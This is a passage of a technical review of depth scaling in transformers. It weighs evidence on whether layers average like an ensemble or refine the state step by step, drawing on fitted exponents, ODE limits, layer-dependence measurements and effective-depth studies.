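The depth exponent $\alpha_L$, estimated from 203 data points, was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the first and last layers were excluded from the depth. The first estimate is six standard errors below an exponent of 3 and less than three below an exponent of 2.

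The formula also predicted held-out data to within about 0.4%, but accuracy on the total loss is weak evidence about the depth term if that term is small. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) calculate that, when developers divide their computing budget optimally, the data, width and depth terms should be in the ratio 3:2:1. Depth would then account for only a sixth of the loss that a larger model or more data could remove. Width and depth also increased together in the Chinchilla models, which makes their effects harder to separate.

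The fitted exponent of 1.2 also calls for caution. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the same 203 points, which should give exponents scattered around the original estimate. Instead, the exponents averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the original is more than nine standard deviations away. Perhaps the fitting procedure stops in different places depending on its settings. The researchers had also excluded the 40 points with the highest losses because these did not follow the same power law. They report that excluding more points gave similar exponents.

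Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents are universal, with a depth exponent of 1, while the coefficients vary with data and architecture. They fit several model families on this assumption. A good fit shows that a depth exponent of 1 is compatible with the data, but not that other values would fit worse. They concede that the evidence on width and depth from the Pythia models is less conclusive than the evidence on training time. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the effects of the two on loss can't be separated.

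Training models of the same width at several depths avoids this problem. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) does this with transformers of 8 to 128 layers, each trained on 30 billion tokens. With the standard design, loss departed from its earlier trend when depth doubled from 64 to 128 layers. With a modified residual stream, loss stayed closer to the trend. A single power law may therefore not fit standard transformers across the whole range of depths, at least when the amount of training is fixed.

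Even if the exponent is exactly 1, the result supports averaging over layers, not over the paths that Veit and colleagues counted. If every path were an equal and independent vote, adding one layer would halve the depth-dependent loss. With an exponent of 1, halving that loss requires doubling the number of layers.

### Refinement with an exponent of 1

The toy students on the smooth path are already an example of refinement with an exponent of 1, which they had until they were well trained. Language models resemble the slow learners, because the next token is often easy to narrow down to a few candidates and developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. Liu and colleagues reply that their formula isolates the loss that would remain after full training, but this is true only if incomplete training adds the same amount of loss at every depth. In their toy students the added loss depended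 on depth, so the exponent changed during training.

Refinement can also give this exponent after training has converged. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, studied models that see inputs with labels and have to predict the label of a new input. The inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. In a simplified model with linear attention, every layer makes the same correction. After $L$ layers, the fraction of the error left in a direction of strength $\lambda$ is

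$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^L$$

This is the refining network from the earlier examples, running in many directions at different speeds. The error in any one direction falls exponentially, but the weak directions take longer, and together they can produce a power law. Suppose the strength of the $k$-th direction is proportional to $k^{-a}$ and its influence on the labels is proportional to $k^{-b}$. Peng and colleagues derive a depth exponent of

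$$\frac{a+b-1}{a}$$

which agrees with an earlier result by Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan. If $b = 1$, the exponent is exactly 1 for any positive $a$. With $a = b = 2$, it is 1.5. So refinement without any averaging can give inverse-depth scaling, although it needs the right kind of data. This model would probably fail the other tests, because its repeated corrections shrink with depth and tend to point the same way.

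If each layer corrected a different feature, its update could be perpendicular to its neighbours' and so look uncorrelated with them, even though it depended on the current state. If the $k$-th feature accounts for a share of the loss proportional to $1/k^2$ and each layer removes the largest remaining share, the loss left after $L$ layers is approximately proportional to $1/L$. The updates in this example would be uneven, unlike those in Pythia, but they might be more even if each layer corrected a mixture of features.

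A noisy refining network, similar to the earlier running mean, comes closest to the measurements. Each layer again moves the state towards its own noisy estimate $v_\ell$ of the target, but always by the same fraction, $1/L$, of the distance:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \frac{v_\ell - h_{\ell-1}}{L}$$

If the state starts at 0, the target is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the final state falls short of the target on average, but the readout can correct this by rescaling. The variance due to noise is about 0.20 with 20 layers and 0.10 with 40, so the loss it causes falls in proportion to $1/L$, an exponent of 1. The updates are similar in size across layers, shrink in proportion to $1/L$ as the network gets deeper, and are almost uncorrelated, as in ensemble averaging.

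Yet unlike fixed votes, these layers respond when one is removed. If the first of 20 layers is missing, the later ones make up for 62% of its update. The depth exponent is therefore evidence about how errors cancel, but not about whether a layer's update depends on the current state. Averaging can even satisfy Greff's definition of refinement, as the running mean did.

### When a deep network approximates a smooth path

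Mathematical work on very deep networks is also compatible with averaging and smooth refinement occurring in the same network. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) scales every update by $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and proves a bound on the distance between a residual network and the smooth path that an ODE describes. This distance may not shrink as layers are added unless the layers' functions change gradually with depth.

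In one example, each layer has a single weight, which is 1 or −1 in alternating layers, and adds its squared weight divided by $L$, the number of layers. Every layer adds $1/L$, so the network's output is 1. An ODE that moves smoothly between the weights passes through zero between every two layers, and its output is 1/3. The difference remains 2/3 at any depth, even though each update becomes very small, so small updates alone are not evidence of a smooth path.

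Sander and colleagues also show that, in networks with linear layers, gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers similar if they start with similar weights and the initial loss is small enough. The network's distance from a smooth limit then shrinks as $1/L$, where $L$ is the depth, so a loss quadratic in that distance would fall as $1/L^2$.

In practice, developers usually give each layer its own random starting weights. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that very deep networks can still approach a smooth path in this case. Each layer behaves like a random sample, and the average over many layers follows an ODE. After a fixed number of training steps, the distance from this limit is at most of order

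$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}$$

where $M$ is the number of units in each layer, such as neurons or attention heads, and the size of the state stays fixed. The first term is the usual error from taking straight steps. The second is sampling error, which falls as more random units contribute. Chizat found close agreement with these rates in a small experiment with ten training examples.

If the infinitely deep network is close to a minimum of the loss, the extra loss from sampling is roughly proportional to the square of the second term, or $1/(LM)$. With $M$ fixed, that gives a depth exponent of 1. Chizat also proves a version for feed-forward layers in which the size $D$ of the state can grow, and the sampling term becomes $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. If $M$ grows in proportion to $D$, the square of the sampling term is proportional to $1/L$ at any width.

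The noisy refining network above is a simple case of this. Its individual updates look unrelated, but the average path is smooth, and each step depends on the current state. Liu and colleagues contrast smooth dynamics with ensemble averaging. Their experiments are evidence against a smooth path that every layer follows closely, but they don't rule out one that the layers follow only on average.

### Neighbouring layers still depend on each other

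Layers whose updates are weakly correlated can still depend on each other, since a layer can respond strongly to its predecessor and write the result in a perpendicular direction. Kim and Lim tracked this dependence during training by measuring how much a layer's update changes when the previous layer's update is missing. In Pythia-410m, the change was typically 35% as large as the update itself at initialisation and 62% at the last checkpoint they studied.

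They extended the measure to groups of up to six neighbouring layers, isolating the part of the last layer's update that appears only when the whole group is present. For groups of six in the same model, this joint part grew from 2% to 98% of the size of the last layer's update. (These percentages are ratios of sizes, not shares of a whole, so they can exceed 100%.) The joint part grew in all seven models, from three families, and for every group size. Removing it from the state always raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same size.

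These results count against independent votes in one of the models that Liu and colleagues used to argue for averaging. They also don't fit the simple noisy refining network, in which removing one of 24 layers' updates would change the next update by only 1/24, or about 4%, of the removed one. For pairs, more than half of the final 62% was already present before training, so the increase during training is better evidence than the final value that training makes the layers depend on each other.

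Dependence was also uneven across the layers of Pythia-410m. The strongest interactions were in a band of early layers after the first. Averaging could still describe the later layers reasonably well, which would fit the weak dependence that Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why layers might average

Peng and colleagues followed up the inverse-depth result by asking why layers would make similar attempts at the same task. They compared linear attention with the usual softmax attention, which is nonlinear and can concentrate almost entirely on a few relevant tokens. On an easy task, the model had to find the example that matched the new input and copy its label, and one nonlinear layer was enough. On a harder task, it had to average the labels of the two most similar examples.

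Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers on the harder task. With nonlinear attention, the loss kept falling with a depth exponent close to 1, whatever mix of strong and weak directions the data contained. For a prediction that averages $L$ layers, Peng and colleagues split the loss exactly into

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

where $A$ is the average squared error of one layer's prediction and $C$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. If $A = 4$ and $C = 1$, one layer has a loss of 4 and ten layers together have a loss of 1.3, but no number of layers can bring it below 1. The shared error $C$ remains because averaging can't cancel a mistake that every layer makes. In the experiment, $A$ and $C$ both settled to constant values as depth increased, so the exponent approached 1.

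Peng and colleagues built voting into their main experiment by keeping the context fixed, so every layer worked from the same examples and the output was equivalent to an average of parallel predictions. The experiment explains how softmax attention can produce many similar votes, but it can't show that a network would learn to vote when its layers are free to build on each other. When the researchers relaxed these restrictions, they saw similar signs of inverse-depth scaling, but they don't yet have a clear theory for this result.

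They also suggest that reusing one set of weights at every layer might keep the benefits of averaging with fewer parameters. But identical layers that receive the same input make identical errors, so $A = C$ in their formula and extra layers do not help. Reuse could help only if the state changes between passes, as it does in refinement.

*DepthBench* (2026) compares several residual stream designs and finds that in most of them, the states become increasingly similar in the deeper layers. The exceptions use several parallel streams or let layers mix the outputs of earlier ones, and their layers continue to make distinct changes. If this similarity is a sign of averaging, the tendency to average may come partly from the standard residual stream and not only from the task.

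### Groups of layers with the same function

Liu and colleagues concede that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent and similar states. They also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which layers form functional groups. Each group performs one stage of the computation, and its layers average out each other's errors. A deeper model then has larger groups instead of more stages. This would explain why some lesions damage specific skills while the average loss still improves with depth as if the layers were voting.

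To illustrate the idea, they repeated an experiment by Meng and colleagues with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for the landmark's name so that the model failed. Then they restored one state at a time from a normal run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, the probability recovered when they restored the state at the landmark's name in a range of earlier layers, or the state at "downtown" in a range of later ones.

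The two ranges suggest two stages, but they are weak evidence for averaging within each stage. A restored state contains everything earlier layers have written, so a fact that a single layer retrieved could still be available many layers later. Liu and colleagues interpret the uneven recovery within each range as a sign of noisy, redundant storage, but they used one prompt and one sample of noise, and the five smaller models they tried gave "Seattle" too little probability even without noise. They also compared their result with published results for three other models and found that the ranges grew roughly in proportion to depth.

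*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports similar stretching in a controlled setting. Transformers trained on artificial hierarchical data spread the same computation over all their layers, though they needed a minimum depth to perform it well. In theory, this computation takes seven successive steps, so the experiment shows composition stretched over extra layers. Each layer of a deeper model can therefore make a smaller change without the layers voting.

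Studies of effective depth also find that the proportions stay about the same. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, examined Qwen-2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. One of their measures locates the point where updates stop opposing the existing state and begin to reinforce it, a change that Csordás and colleagues had observed earlier. In all but one of 36 measurements, this happened between 56% and 75% of the way through the network, and there was no clear trend with model size. Neither harder problems nor additional training on long chains of reasoning consistently moved the change to a later layer.

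Hu and colleagues conclude that language models don't make full use of their depth. They suggest that larger models have more layers that make minor refinements, which improves precision without adding new kinds of computation. The stable proportion is consistent with functional groups that grow with depth, but it doesn't show that the later layers are idle, since both votes and small refinements can reinforce the state.

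Their other measures are less reliable, as they acknowledge. One uses the logit lens to find the point where the decoded prediction has moved most of the way to the final one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long reasoning, that point was 89% of the way through the network on AIME24 but only 7% on GSM8K. Both are sets of maths problems, so a difference that large probably reflects the measure more than the model's use of its layers.
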